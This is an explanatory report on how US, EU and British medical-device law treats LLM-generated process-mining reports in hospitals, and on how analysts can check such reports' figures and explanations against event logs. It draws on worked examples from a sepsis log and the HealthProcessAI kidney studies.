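The fourth criterion, independent review, is the hardest for an LLM to meet. Software for urgent decisions does not meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice, and time pressure increases automation bias. For other software, the FDA recommends that makers state the intended users and patients, identify the input data, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the results of clinical validation studies. A tool that has not been through clinical validation has no such results. Its makers may meet the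 criterion in another way, but it is difficult to see what could replace those results.

In one of the agency's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but it is still a device because doctors cannot see which inputs it used, how independent the validation data were, or which variables influenced the recommendation. An LLM can attach a reason to every recommendation, but that reason is also generated text and may not reflect what led the LLM to the recommendation. A doctor can review the recommendation only by going back to the data.

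### European Union: benefit to individual patients

EU law has no equivalent list of excluded administrative software. Makers and hospitals rely on the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), known as MDCG 2019-11. The group consists of representatives of the member states, and its guidance is not legally binding. The European Commission announced a revised version on 17 June 2025 in *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025).

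The European Commission's flowchart *Is your software a Medical Device?* also sets out the guidance's five questions. The first two are whether the product is software and whether it is an accessory to a device or controls one. The third is whether it does more with data than store, archive, communicate or search them, which an LLM that writes reports does. The fourth is whether it acts for the benefit of individual patients, and this usually decides the outcome for process mining. If it does, the fifth is whether it has a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment.

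A May 2025 draft of the revision gives examples of software that is not a device because it fails the test of individual benefit, including software intended only to aggregate population data and software that provides generic treatment pathways not directed to individual patients. The Medical Device Coordination Group also considers a program, similar to process mining, that tracks a laboratory's test volumes, turnaround times and pending tests in real time. This program falls outside device law because its purpose is to help the laboratory improve its operations. An emergency department's report on waiting times should fall outside for the same reason.

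Another example shows that a program with operational goals can still be a medical device. The program calculates a risk score from a patient's breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. The score triggers care that should reduce readmissions, length of stay and transfers to intensive care. A hospital manager would recognise all three as performance targets, but the program is a medical device because it works by identifying particular patients.

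If a report generator qualifies as a device, its risk class depends on what the information is for. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent certifying organisation, called a notified body, must normally assess devices in class IIa or above.

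Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system that is itself a medical device is "high-risk" if device law requires a third party to assess it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. This excludes some class I devices, which makers certify themselves. Makers of high-risk systems have duties on data quality, risk management, human oversight, logging and accuracy, in addition to their duties under device law.

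For high-risk AI in medical devices, these duties apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives this date for products under sectoral safety law and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The delay became law on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay does not apply to medical device law, so a sepsis alarm that needs certification as a device already needs it today.

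The AI Act's role in regulating medical AI could shrink before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's health committee has largely kept that proposal. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, objects that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. A hospital signing a contract that runs past 2028 should ask the supplier who will pay for compliance with or without this change.

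### United Kingdom: when a summary is not a device

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has not published comparable guidance on process-mining reports. Its closest guidance is *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026). This covers AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write it up, often with an LLM. It applies in England, Scotland and Wales, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

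A scribe that only summarises a consultation for the clinician to review, or drafts a discharge letter from the patient's record, is not a medical device. The MHRA regards both uses as administrative because they are not meant to derive or recommend new information that would affect a clinical decision. By analogy, software that puts the contents of a process map into words for somebody to check has no medical purpose either.

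Adding recommendations can make software a medical device. One of the agency's examples is a scribe with an optional "generated insights" feature that suggests diagnoses and treatments. The supplier describes the product as administrative and warns that the insights do not replace traditional diagnosis. The product is still a medical device, because general disclaimers do not cancel a medical purpose that the supplier makes clear elsewhere.

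Marketing alone can also make a tool a medical device. The guidance describes two scribes with identical functions, and the second becomes a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A hospital should therefore read the supplier's website and sales slides as well as the label before deciding that a report generator is unregulated. If the hospital built the tool itself from a general-purpose LLM, it should write its own statement of intended purpose and take legal advice on whether it counts as the maker.

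Doctors' organisations have criticised this approach. The Royal College of Physicians objects in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that regulators may treat similar products differently because of how suppliers market them, and argues that a summary which informs diagnosis or treatment is "decision support in all but name". Critics cited in the BMJ Group's *AI scribes* say that the rule leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. Both objections apply to generated reports. Choosing which of seven arrows on a process map to mention is a judgement, and it can influence a decision even if the report recommends nothing.

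### Three sentences under three regimes

Regulators classify software functions rather than sentences, but it helps to consider how each regime would treat a function designed to produce a particular sentence. The first two examples here come from the invented sepsis report or restate it. The third assumes that the software also receives live data and that a seventh patient, G, is still in the department.

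| Sentence | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The median wait from triage to antibiotic was 65 minutes." | Not a device: administrative support | Not a device: population data | Not a device: summarises records |
| "The department should give the antibiotic at triage, without waiting for the blood culture." | Unclear: depends on whether it counts as administrative or as decision support | Probably not a device: a generic pathway | Unclear: goes beyond a summary, but is not about one patient |
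| "Patient G shows signs of sepsis, and staff should act within six hours." | Device | Device, probably class IIb or III | Device |

Reporting a waiting time does not bring a product under medical device law in any jurisdiction, provided the supplier makes no medical claims for it. A report that wrongly gave the wait as 35 minutes would have the same legal status.

The EU, the US and Great Britain treat the pathway recommendation differently. The EU draft mentions generic treatment pathways by name, so a maker there has a good argument that the function is not a device. The argument is weaker if the software applies the pathway to individual patients. In the US, a maker could present the recommendation as business analytics about a department. But it also advises clinicians on treating a disease, and if it is read that way, it would have to meet all four criteria. It would probably fail the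 fourth, because treatment for suspected sepsis is urgent and the tool has no validation results. In Great Britain, the MHRA warns that software may become a device when its maker intends it to make recommendations that go beyond administrative support. All the MHRA's examples concern individual patients, however, so it is unclear whether the warning covers recommendations for a whole department. A hospital or supplier in doubt can ask the agency.

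The warning about patient G is the clearest case. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and alert a professional. Having six hours to review the advice is unlikely to exempt the warning, because the agency also treats a prediction of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as a device function. In the EU, the software acts for the benefit of one patient in a critical condition. The Medical Device Coordination Group's indicative table puts software for critical conditions in class IIb if it drives clinical management and in class III if it diagnoses or treats. The British guidance does not list a sepsis alarm among its examples, but detecting a disease in a patient is by definition a medical purpose.

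Small changes in wording can make even this case unclear. Suppose the report on last year's data contains the sentence "patients with an infection and a high temperature need treatment within six hours". It names no patient, so in the EU it looks like a generic pathway, and in an American manager's annual review it might pass as information about a patient population. But a nurse who has read it may apply it to the next feverish patient. An LLM can easily produce such a sentence from a map that shows a median of six hours between infection and sepsis. Half of the patients had already developed sepsis by then, so the median does not show that treatment can safely wait six hours.

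### How a report drifts across the line

Software that starts outside device law can become a medical device without anyone deciding that it should. The MHRA warns that makers of AI scribes can quickly add functions to a flexible underlying technology, and that each change may alter the intended purpose. For a report generator, the change might be a live data feed, a button that shows which patients an arrow on the process map represents, or a list of the patients at highest risk. A hospital could make such a change itself by adding one line to a prompt, such as "name the patients who most need attention today".

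LLMs also produce advice that nobody requested. The regulator holds that unintended output does not in itself create a new intended purpose, but that makers should design their products to behave consistently with the stated purpose. HealthProcessAI's rubric makes this harder because it gives higher scores for "actionable insights", so a developer who chose prompts by that score would favor prompts that produce recommendations. Its merged report on kidney outcomes already contained advice about treatment, although it was based on population data.

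A report's use can drift even if the software stays the same. A doctor who takes the sepsis report to the bedside has moved it from step 1 to step 4, but the maker's intended purpose has not changed, and misuse by a customer does not necessarily make the product a device. The hospital's written permission may then be the only rule against that use. Someone should reread the permission whenever the prompt, the data feed or the group of readers changes. Reports that name patients, use live data or set a time limit for treatment need particular attention, because these features tend to make software more likely to count as a device.

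A report that falls outside medical device law may still be unsafe. In its EU guidance, the Medical Device Coordination Group states that the risk of harm is not a criterion for whether software is a device. A recommendation affecting every sepsis patient can therefore remain unregulated while a warning about one patient needs certification. The legal decision also doesn't show that a report is accurate, because nobody has to examine any reports to make it.

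In April 2025 NHS England, working with the MHRA, issued guidance that classed AI scribes which produce summaries as medical devices, as PharmiWeb reported. Fifteen months later MHRA guidance put products that only summarise outside device law, and the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI has proposed a clearer definition, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The change in legal status affected who has to produce evidence, without making any scribe more or less accurate. The maker of a medical device must support its medical claims with clinical evidence, but for a report generator outside device law, that work may fall to the hospital.

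## Checking the report's figures against the log

An analyst with the event log can check nearly every figure in a generated report without a clinician's help. The reports are short enough to check in full. In the HealthProcessAI test, Illueca-Fernandez and colleagues recorded average lengths of about 1,100 to 2,000 tokens, or roughly 800 to 1,500 words. It makes sense to finish this check before clinicians see the report. Otherwise, they may spend time explaining delays that never happened.

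### From sentence to query

The analyst first splits the report into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own. A sentence with "and" often contains two claims, and one with "because" nearly always does. For each claim, the analyst writes a query, an instruction to select the relevant patients and events and calculate a result from them. The analyst then runs the query on the full log and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or not derivable (no query on this log could settle it).

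Here is the procedure for the report on the invented sepsis log.

| Claim | Query | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six patients received an antibiotic. | Count patients with an antibiotic event | 6 of 6 | Supported |
| The median wait from triage to antibiotic was 65 minutes. | Subtract triage time from antibiotic time for each patient, then take the median | 65 min | Supported |
| Three patients waited more than an hour. | Count waits above 60 minutes | 3 | Supported |
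| One patient had no blood culture. | Count patients without a blood culture event | 1 | Supported only as "no recorded blood culture" |
| Patients who had a blood culture first waited longer. | Compare the median waits of the two groups | 92.5 min and 35 min | Supported |
| Staff held back the antibiotic until they had taken the sample. | None, because the log has no reasons | – | Not derivable |
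| Low nurse staffing added to the delays. | None, because the log has no staffing data | – | Not derivable |

The analyst should write each query from the wording of the report's sentence and run it on the log, rather than look the figure up on the process map. If the report had given the median wait as 35 minutes, the map would have seemed to confirm it, because the arrow from triage to antibiotic shows 35 minutes.

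A supported claim agrees with the log, but the log may be wrong about what happened on the ward. Claims that are not derivable from the log may still be true, so they should move from the report's findings to a separate list of questions for people who know the department.

### Six kinds of numerical error

Numerical errors in these reports tend to take a few recurring forms. The false sentences below are all about the invented log.

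| Error | False sentence | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented number | "Patients waited a median of 25 minutes to see a doctor." | No event for seeing a doctor |
| Wrong denominator | "Three in five patients waited more than an hour for an antibiotic." | Three in six; "three in five" is true only of patients with a recorded culture |
| Wrong unit | "The median wait for an antibiotic was 3,900 minutes." | 3,900 seconds, or 65 minutes |
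| Reversed direction | "Four patients received the antibiotic before the blood culture." | Four had the culture first, and one had the antibiotic first |
| Events counted as patients | "The department treated 29 patients." | 29 events, six patients |
| Invented cohort | "Among patients with pneumonia, the median wait was 65 minutes." | Patients with suspected sepsis, and no record of pneumonia |

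Unit errors can start in the text given to the LLM. *Abstractions, Scenarios, and Prompt Definitions for Process Mining with LLMs* (Berti, Schuster and van der Aalst, 2023) turned process maps into text for GPT-4. One line in its example gives the time between two steps in the handling of traffic fines as 5184000.0, with no unit. The figure is 60 days in seconds, but the LLM has to infer that. In an answer about travel expenses, GPT-4 called 13805149.2 a high "performance time" without converting it to about 160 days.

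HealthProcessAI's first sepsis case counts events as patients. Illueca-Fernandez and colleagues write that the busiest pathway had 14,940 "cases", but the log has only 7,131 patients, and one patient can follow the same arrow on the map many times. The map probably covers even fewer patients, because the team reports that all its trajectories end in sepsis, with 1,206 patients, and the map's other percentages also correspond to whole numbers of patients out of 1,206.

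The merged report for this case links more than three temperature cycles to two to three times the risk of sepsis. If everyone on the map developed sepsis, this ratio cannot be calculated from the map, because there is nobody without sepsis to compare these patients with. The LLM would then have had to take the ratio from outside the data or make it up.

Some errors are visible without the log. In Case II, the team give 18 direct moves from heart damage to multi-organ damage, then give 105 for the same moves in the next sentence. They also write that 80.74% of the patients with sepsis started at low risk, while the merged report has 90.7%. All but one of the other percentages fit 108 patients with sepsis and 663 without, which add up to the 771 in the log. The exception is 30.11% for direct moves from low risk to multi-organ damage, which matches no whole number of patients out of 108. The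 80.74% doesn't match one either, but 98 patients would give 90.74%, so the merged report is probably right and the text has one wrong digit.

### The kidney figures in HealthProcessAI

The two kidney cases contain more errors, and they are easier to check because the process maps come from studies that members of the team had already published. Both studies compare people in Stockholm who had started proton pump inhibitors (PPIs) with people who had started H2 blockers, another kind of stomach-acid drug. They measure kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which doctors calculate from a blood test.

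Case IV comes from *Validation of an interactive process mining methodology for clinical epidemiology* (Chen, Abtahi and colleagues, 2024), which followed 100,803 new users of PPIs and 9,774 new users of H2 blockers. Its map has four events: starting the drug, losing at least 30% of eGFR, starting dialysis or receiving a transplant, and death. The table compares statements in the HealthProcessAI paper with that study.

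| Statement in HealthProcessAI | Original study | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "2.7-9x higher eGFR decline risk" with PPIs | 9.02% of PPI users and 3.37% of H2 blocker users lost at least 30% of eGFR | 2.7 supported as a ratio of shares, 9 contradicted |
| 19.34% of PPI users and 2.16% of H2 blocker users died | 12.06% and 2.16% | PPI figure contradicted |
| PPI users declined "to 9.02% function" | 9.02% is a share of patients | Contradicted |
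| The patients were "sepsis survivors" | New users of either drug | Contradicted |
| "18–24 months median progression" | Shares and hazard ratios, but no median time to decline | Not derivable from the article |

The lower end of the first range is 9.02 divided by 3.37, which is 2.7. The upper end matches the ratio for death in the HealthProcessAI text, where 19.34 divided by 2.16 is 8.95, but no ratio for kidney decline. Most likely, the ratio for death ended up in a range for kidney decline. The 9.0% on the next line of the table may instead have become "9x".

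The event totals in the original study show that the 19.34% death figure behind that ratio is also wrong. Every patient has one event for starting the drug, plus one for each later outcome. If 12.06% of PPI users died, the log should have about 122,214 events (100,803 patients × 1.2124 events per patient), and Chen and colleagues report 122,219. If 19.34% died, it would have about 129,552. The true ratio for death is therefore 5.6, so "9x" would be wrong even if the label were changed from kidney decline to death.

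The source of the 19.34% figure is unclear. The HealthProcessAI text also reports that 9.99% of PPI users declined and gives a "transition probability" of 2.06% on the way to death. These add up to 12.05%, so they are probably the shares of patients who died without and with an earlier decline in kidney function, respectively. If so, the text took the right numbers from the map but attached them to the wrong events.

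Reading shares of patients as levels of kidney function makes the results sound far worse than they are. A person with 9% of normal function would typically be close to needing dialysis. In the original study, 0.16% is the share of PPI users who started dialysis or received a transplant, about 160 people, but it appears in HealthProcessAI as "0.16% function". The text also describes H2 blocker users as "maintaining 30% function", although the event "Decline30%" means that a patient has lost at least 30% of their starting kidney function and may still have up to 70% of it.

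"Sepsis survivors" is an invented cohort. Chen and colleagues included adults who first collected one of the drugs between 2007 and 2010 and had a blood test for kidney function in the year before. They did not require sepsis for inclusion, and they do not list it among the other illnesses. The phrase may have carried over from the two sepsis cases in the same project, but that is a guess.

Even the correct figure of 2.7 needs the label "unadjusted", because it compares raw shares in groups with median ages of 59 and 48. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and medicines, the hazard ratio for losing 30% of eGFR or needing dialysis or a transplant was 1.61. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups. Recalculation cannot answer the clinical question of whether the drug causes any of the difference.

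Case III uses *The Assessment of the Association of Proton Pump Inhibitor Usage* (Chen, Abtahi and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study of people whose kidney function was already reduced. Its simplified map has three boxes, for mild or no loss of function (stages G1 and G2), moderate loss (G3) and severe loss (G4 and G5). Illueca-Fernandez and colleagues write that 88.69% of PPI users "progress directly" to G3. But the arrow from "start" shows only where each person began, so these patients were already at G3 when they started the drug.

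The HealthProcessAI text makes a similar mistake with the arrows to "end". It reports that 20.71% of PPI users and 11.67% of H2 blocker users progressed to "End states", and treats this as a sign of worse outcomes. But every patient reaches "end", because it marks the last measurement. In the original study, 23.6% of PPI users were last seen at G1 or G2, 55.7% at G3 and 20.7% at G4 or G5, which adds up to 100%. The difference between PPI and H2 blocker users at G4 or G5 is real, but it is a difference in the stage at which patients were last seen.

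The times in Case III are harder to judge. According to the merged report, PPI users took 9.39 weeks to move from G1 or G2 to G3, and H2 blocker users took 12.09. Chen and colleagues give medians of 0.77 and 1.10 months, or about 3.3 and 4.8 weeks. The longer times could be means, which a few very long intervals can raise far above the median. If so, the numbers may be right, and the error is that the report doesn't label them as means.

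The merged report also uses these times to support the wrong finding. After adjustment, PPI users did not move from G1 or G2 to G3 at a significantly different rate (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.75–1.12), but they moved from G3 to G4 or G5 at a clearly higher rate (hazard ratio 1.75). A reader who checked only whether the study found faster progression with PPIs would have accepted the claim and missed that its evidence came from a different step.

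The original article also contains an error. Its abstract and table give the confidence interval for the 1.75 as 1.49 to 2.06, but its text gives 1.49 to 1.52, which is impossible because the interval has to contain the estimate. Because of errors like this, a published paper is only a substitute for the log. HealthProcessAI's files include better evidence. Its *Project Structure* lists stored matrices (the tables behind process maps) for two studies, as well as the kidney prompts and folders of generated reports for each case.

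Some of these errors may be human mistakes rather than LLM hallucinations. The merged report is LLM output, but people may have shortened it for the paper. The passages about "9.02% function" and "End states" are in the paper's own results section, and Illueca-Fernandez and colleagues disclose in the preprint that they used AI in the manuscript only for proofreading and readability. Kaile Chen is first author of both kidney studies and second author of HealthProcessAI, yet the same errors appear in the August 2025 preprint and the January 2026 article. The origin of a false figure makes no difference to a hospital deciding whether to use a report. Measuring the LLMs' error rate would require comparing the stored reports with the matrices.

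### What a condensed log leaves out

Berti and colleagues condensed their logs because a full log would not fit into GPT-4's prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in HealthProcessAI, has a larger limit of a million tokens, which is probably enough for a log of 15,000 events. Privacy is still a reason to send only a summary, as HealthProcessAI does.

Summaries commonly take two forms. One is the process map written as text, with a count and an average or median time for each arrow. The other is a list of the most frequent traces with their counts and total durations. The map does not show how one patient's successive steps connect. The list omits the times of the steps and, if it is cut short, the rarer traces. Omitting the rarer traces is a severe loss in hospital data. In HealthProcessAI's Case I, most patients had a trace that nobody else shared, so any short list would leave most of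 them out.

In the invented log, patient A waited 15 minutes from blood culture to antibiotic, and patient D waited 55. If these two intervals were swapped, and the patients' moves to the ward shifted accordingly, every count and median on the map would stay the same, but the median wait from triage to antibiotic would rise from 65 to 72.5 minutes. An LLM that receives only the map cannot distinguish the two versions of the log, however capable it is, so any median wait from triage to antibiotic that it reports is a guess.

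Berti and colleagues also consider condensed input good enough for many questions about the order of activities, but not for questions about time or other columns in the log. For those, they have the LLM propose a hypothesis and write a database query, which the user runs on the full log. The LLM then interprets the result.

### How LLMs perform on process-mining tasks

Berti and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on four public logs, two of them medical, including the *Sepsis Cases* log. They asked it to describe each process, find anomalies, explain delays and suggest improvements, and rated the answers as useful, partly useful or poor. The descriptions were satisfactory for all four logs. GPT-4 did well at finding anomalies in the traffic fines and travel expenses logs but fell below expectations on both medical logs. The team suggest that it knew too little about medical processes and struggled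 with long, irregular traces. GPT-4 also explained delays better from a list of traces, where repeated work was easier to spot, than from a process map.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old and current models have much more medical knowledge. The ratings also measured whether an answer was useful, not whether its numbers were right. An answer could pass the descriptive test by identifying the process and its main steps.

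Evidence from 2026 is closer to what a hospital needs, but there is little of it. The HealthProcessAI team noticed hallucinations but did not report how many. In *CliniCIRCA*, the study of timelines from discharge summaries, people found 629 errors, of which 608 were timing errors and only seven were hallucinations. The task was different, but this suggests that a checker who looks only for invented facts will miss most errors. A report can attach a real number to the wrong event without inventing anything, as the kidney cases show.

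### Which safeguards help

The most effective safeguard is to have a script calculate each figure from the log and insert it into the text, so that the LLM writes only the words around it. This prevents miscopied numbers and most unit errors, but the LLM can still describe a correct figure wrongly. A script could have supplied the correct 9.02% to the sentence about kidney function, and the sentence would still have been wrong.

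The script can also calculate the wrong quantity. A query that counts only antibiotics given immediately after triage returns 35 minutes for the invented log, the same misleading figure as on the map. The risk is higher when an LLM writes the query, since few clinicians can read database code. A hospital can test each query on a small log after somebody has worked out the correct results by hand. A log of six patients is enough to reveal this error.

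Linking every claim to its query makes the remaining mistakes easier to find. For example, a reader who checked "2.7-9x higher eGFR decline risk" would see a query that divides one share by another and returns 2.7. Sentences without a link would be easy to spot as explanations or inventions. A link proves only that a calculation exists, so somebody must still compare the calculation's definition with the sentence, including the patient group, the two events and the unit. This takes much less time than writing the query from scratch.

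Restricted prompts take little effort and are worth using, but the hallucinations in HealthProcessAI show that they are not sufficient. Illueca-Fernandez and colleagues call their method "deterministic constraint injection", but the LLM can still produce text that violates the constraints. A program that scans the finished report is stricter. It could compare every activity and patient group in the text with the names in the log, and it would have flagged "sepsis survivors".

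Running the same prompt several times gives the weakest protection. Berti and colleagues got slightly different but similarly useful answers from run to run. If a figure changes between runs on the same log, at least one version is wrong, so repetition quickly finds unstable claims. But a figure may also be wrong in every run, just as several models can agree on an error. For example, an LLM that reads 35 minutes off the arrow will probably do so each time.

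When a figure fails the check, the analyst should correct it and find every explanation and recommendation that depends on it. HealthProcessAI's merged report lists "deprescribing protocols" among the implications of Case IV, in the same row as the "2.7-9x" risk. A reader who accepts a ninefold risk may want to take patients off the drug quickly, but the adjusted figure is 1.61, which warrants a more careful discussion. The analyst should therefore send the recommendation back for review along with the number.

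## Checking whether the explanation fits clinical reality

A report can pass every check against the log and still mislead its readers. Suppose an LLM wrote this about the invented sepsis department: "The move to the ward was the slowest step, with a median of 125 minutes after the antibiotic, so staff should hand patients over faster." The 125 minutes matches the process map. But if the ward had closed beds that day after a norovirus outbreak, there was nowhere to send the patients, and a faster handover would have saved no time.

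A reviewer cannot detect this kind of error just by recalculating the figures. The reviewer also has to find out how the events got into the log, which patients are missing from it, and why patients received the care they did.

### When staff typed and when care happened

In the invented log, patient C's antibiotic appears before the blood culture. Late data entry could explain this, but a report might still recommend training on the order of the two steps. Before anyone books the training, a reviewer should look for a time that nobody entered by hand. If the laboratory's system shows that C's sample arrived at 10:42, staff took the sample before they gave the antibiotic at 10:45 and recorded the culture late.

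Gaps in recording are rarely random. In their COVID-19 log, Ardimento and colleagues found more deviations in emergency stays of under four hours, where a small shift in one timestamp can make it look as if staff broke a rule. Some patients had monitoring events recorded minutes before their arrival because the team had estimated the arrival time. They think the missing emergency visits probably reflect overloaded staff who did not document them. If so, a report comparing busy and quiet shifts could wrongly state that staff skip steps under pressure, when they carry out the steps without documenting them.

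The measured time between disease stages can also depend on when patients are tested. Suppose two patients' kidney function falls below the threshold for severe loss on 1 March. If one has a blood test on 8 March and the other on 1 June, their declines appear in the log 12 weeks apart. This matters for HealthProcessAI's comparison of the two stomach-acid drugs, in which kidney disease seemed to progress faster in PPI users than in H2 blocker users. In the smaller of the two Stockholm studies behind that report, Chen and colleagues recorded a median of 11 kidney-function results over 23 months for PPI users and 10 over 33 months for H2 blocker users, or roughly one test every two months against one every three. More frequent tests shorten the measured time between stages even if the kidneys decline at the same speed.

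The temperature findings in HealthProcessAI's first sepsis case may have a similar origin. The merged report presents swings in temperature as a central indicator of sepsis. Illueca-Fernandez and colleagues counted any temperature above 37.5 °C as high, so a patient with hourly readings of 37.4, 37.6, 37.4 and 37.6 °C changes state three times even though the readings differ by only 0.2 °C. The busiest arrow on the map represents 14,940 moves, an average of more than 12 for each of the 1,206 patients the map appears to cover. Patients who stay longer also have more time to accumulate these moves.

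A state's name can also mislead readers. In this log, "infection" means a white blood cell count above or below set limits, and surgery or steroids can raise the count without an infection. A clinician who reads "patients moved from fever to infection" would assume that somebody had diagnosed an infection.

*On the Creation of Object-Centric Event Logs from Patient Journeys* (Bala, Borak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep these distinctions visible. The method builds one log of when things happened and another of when somebody reported them, and it marks each fact as having occurred, as planned, or as explicitly denied. If a fact is absent, it may still have happened. In a test on 280 synthetic patients, 46% of the 13,684 reported facts were denied, planned or without a usable time, so they did not become events. These were patients' accounts, and hospital records should have fewer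 undated facts, but the same marking would help with patient E, because "staff decided against a blood culture" and "nobody recorded a blood culture" lead to very different conclusions about care.

For every event an explanation depends on, the reviewer needs to know who or what set its timestamp and whether a missing entry means the care was not given.

### Which patients are missing

HealthProcessAI's organ-damage case kept 771 patients (1.9%) from 40,336 intensive-care records. The team included only patients with results for creatinine, aspartate transaminase and troponin I, which they used as signs of kidney, liver and heart damage. Requiring all three results is sensible for testing software, but it leaves a poor basis for the merged report's main finding in this case, "Cardiac damage as gateway to sepsis".

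Troponin is a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle. Doctors usually measure it when they suspect a heart problem, so a map built from the test records can overstate how common heart damage is. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 intensive-care patients have heart damage, and it is equally common with and without sepsis. Doctors measure troponin in 60% of the patients with heart damage and 5% of the others, so the log contains 600 patients with heart damage and 450 without. If testing does not depend on sepsis, 57% of the septic patients in the log have heart damage, compared with 10% of all septic patients in the unit. The map's counts are correct, but they make it look as if most patients who develop sepsis have heart damage first.

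The published maps don't show how strong this effect was in the real data. But the second map for the same case, which covers patients who did not develop sepsis, undermines the word "gateway". On that map, the most common route from low risk also led to cardiac damage (204 patients). Among patients who did develop sepsis, the most common route from low risk led straight to multi-organ damage (39 patients).

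The merged report supports its finding by stating that 68% of sepsis came "via cardiac route". The way the team defined the states of organ damage makes a high figure likely. There are seven states: one for each organ, one for each pair, and one for all three. Four of the seven include the heart, including three of the four multi-organ states. The same is true of the kidneys and the liver. To judge the 68%, a reader needs the corresponding shares for those two organs and for patients without sepsis.

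The kidney studies have a milder version of the same problem, because their database covers only people who had a blood test for kidney function. Chen and colleagues point out that younger and healthier people are less likely to be in it. Their study included only people with reduced kidney function, and the median age was 81 for PPI users and 78 for H2 blocker users.

It helps to ask how patients got into the log and whether the supposed cause could have made their inclusion more likely. An analyst can often answer part of this by comparing patients in the log with those left out, for example on age, length of stay and sepsis rate.

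### A map on which everyone develops sepsis

In HealthProcessAI's infection case, every path on the map ends in sepsis. According to the text, 98.92% of patients "began with" a high temperature, but 97.18% of the same patients also had a normal temperature. These figures add up to far more than 100%, so they must be the shares of patients who were ever in each state. If the first figure showed that fever leads to sepsis, the second would make a normal temperature almost as strong a warning sign.

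Whether fever raises the risk depends on the patients missing from the map. If the map shows everyone with sepsis, about 5,925 of the log's 7,131 patients are missing. The table shows the risk under two invented assumptions about them.

| | Fever equally common without sepsis | Fever in half of patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis who had a high temperature | 1,193 of 1,206 | 1,193 of 1,206 |
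| Patients without sepsis who had a high temperature | 5,861 of 5,925 | 2,963 of 5,925 |
| Risk of sepsis after a high temperature | 17% | 29% |
| Risk of sepsis without a high temperature | 17% | 0.4% |

Fever makes no difference under one assumption and raises the risk more than sixtyfold under the other. The process map would be the same in either case, and so would any LLM report based only on that map.

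In this dataset, a patient counts as having sepsis when antibiotics and cultures indicate a suspected infection and the patient's organ function score worsens. Doctors often take cultures and start antibiotics because of a fever, so the path from fever to sepsis may be partly circular, reflecting how doctors respond to fever. The definition also makes the merged report's advice on "early intervention protocols" harder to interpret, because these patients were already receiving antibiotics by the time they met it.

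The overlap is more direct in the organ-damage case. The team used creatinine to identify kidney damage, but creatinine also contributes to the organ-function score that defines sepsis. A move from kidney damage to sepsis therefore partly reflects the same high creatinine being counted under both labels.

Experts can remove such overlaps before anyone draws the map. In the larger Stockholm study, the epidemiologists in Chen and colleagues' team noticed that a 30% loss of kidney function overlapped with end-stage kidney disease, and had end-stage kidney disease removed as a separate event. An LLM that receives only the finished map lacks the definitions needed to detect the overlap, unless somebody includes them in the prompt.

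When a report names a warning sign of sepsis, the reviewer should ask how often the same sign appeared in patients who did not develop sepsis. If that data is missing from the log or the analyst filtered it out, the report can describe what happened before sepsis but not what makes sepsis more likely.

### Why doctors chose the drug

Confounding by indication is a false treatment effect that arises because patients given one treatment already differed from the others. In the invented example below, two drugs have the same effect on the kidneys, but doctors give one to more high-risk patients.

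| | Drug A: patients with kidney decline | Drug B: patients with kidney decline |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 60 of 600 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Low-risk patients | 8 of 400 (2%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| All patients | 68 of 1,000 (6.8%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |

The drugs do equally well within each risk group, but overall, drug A appears to almost double the risk. A process map with one set of arrows per drug would show only the overall figures in the bottom row.

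The comparison of PPIs with H2 blockers has this structure. In the larger study by Chen and colleagues, the two groups already differed at the start. The last column gives the hazard ratio for kidney decline linked to each characteristic, whichever drug the patient took. Kidney decline here means dialysis, a transplant or a loss of at least 30% of kidney function.

| Characteristic at the start | PPI users | H2 blocker users | Hazard ratio for kidney decline |
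|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 38% | 23% | 2.11 |
| Cardiovascular disease, including high blood pressure | 49% | 34% | 2.24 |
| Diabetes | 12.5% | 9.2% | 1.56 |
| Medicine against blood clots | 27.5% | 14.4% | 1.40 |
| Moderately or severely reduced kidney function | 11.3% | 5.9% | 2.15–4.70 |

Every characteristic in the table was more common among PPI users, and each was linked to faster kidney decline. Some of the raw difference between 9.02% and 3.37% would therefore have appeared even if the drugs were equally safe. The hazard ratio of 1.61 (95% confidence interval 1.44–1.80) is adjusted for these characteristics, as well as for sex, chronic lung disease, stomach and bowel disease, and the use of statins and anti-inflammatory painkillers. The researchers concluded that PPI use is a risk factor for kidney decline, but warned that unmeasured differences could have influenced the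 result.

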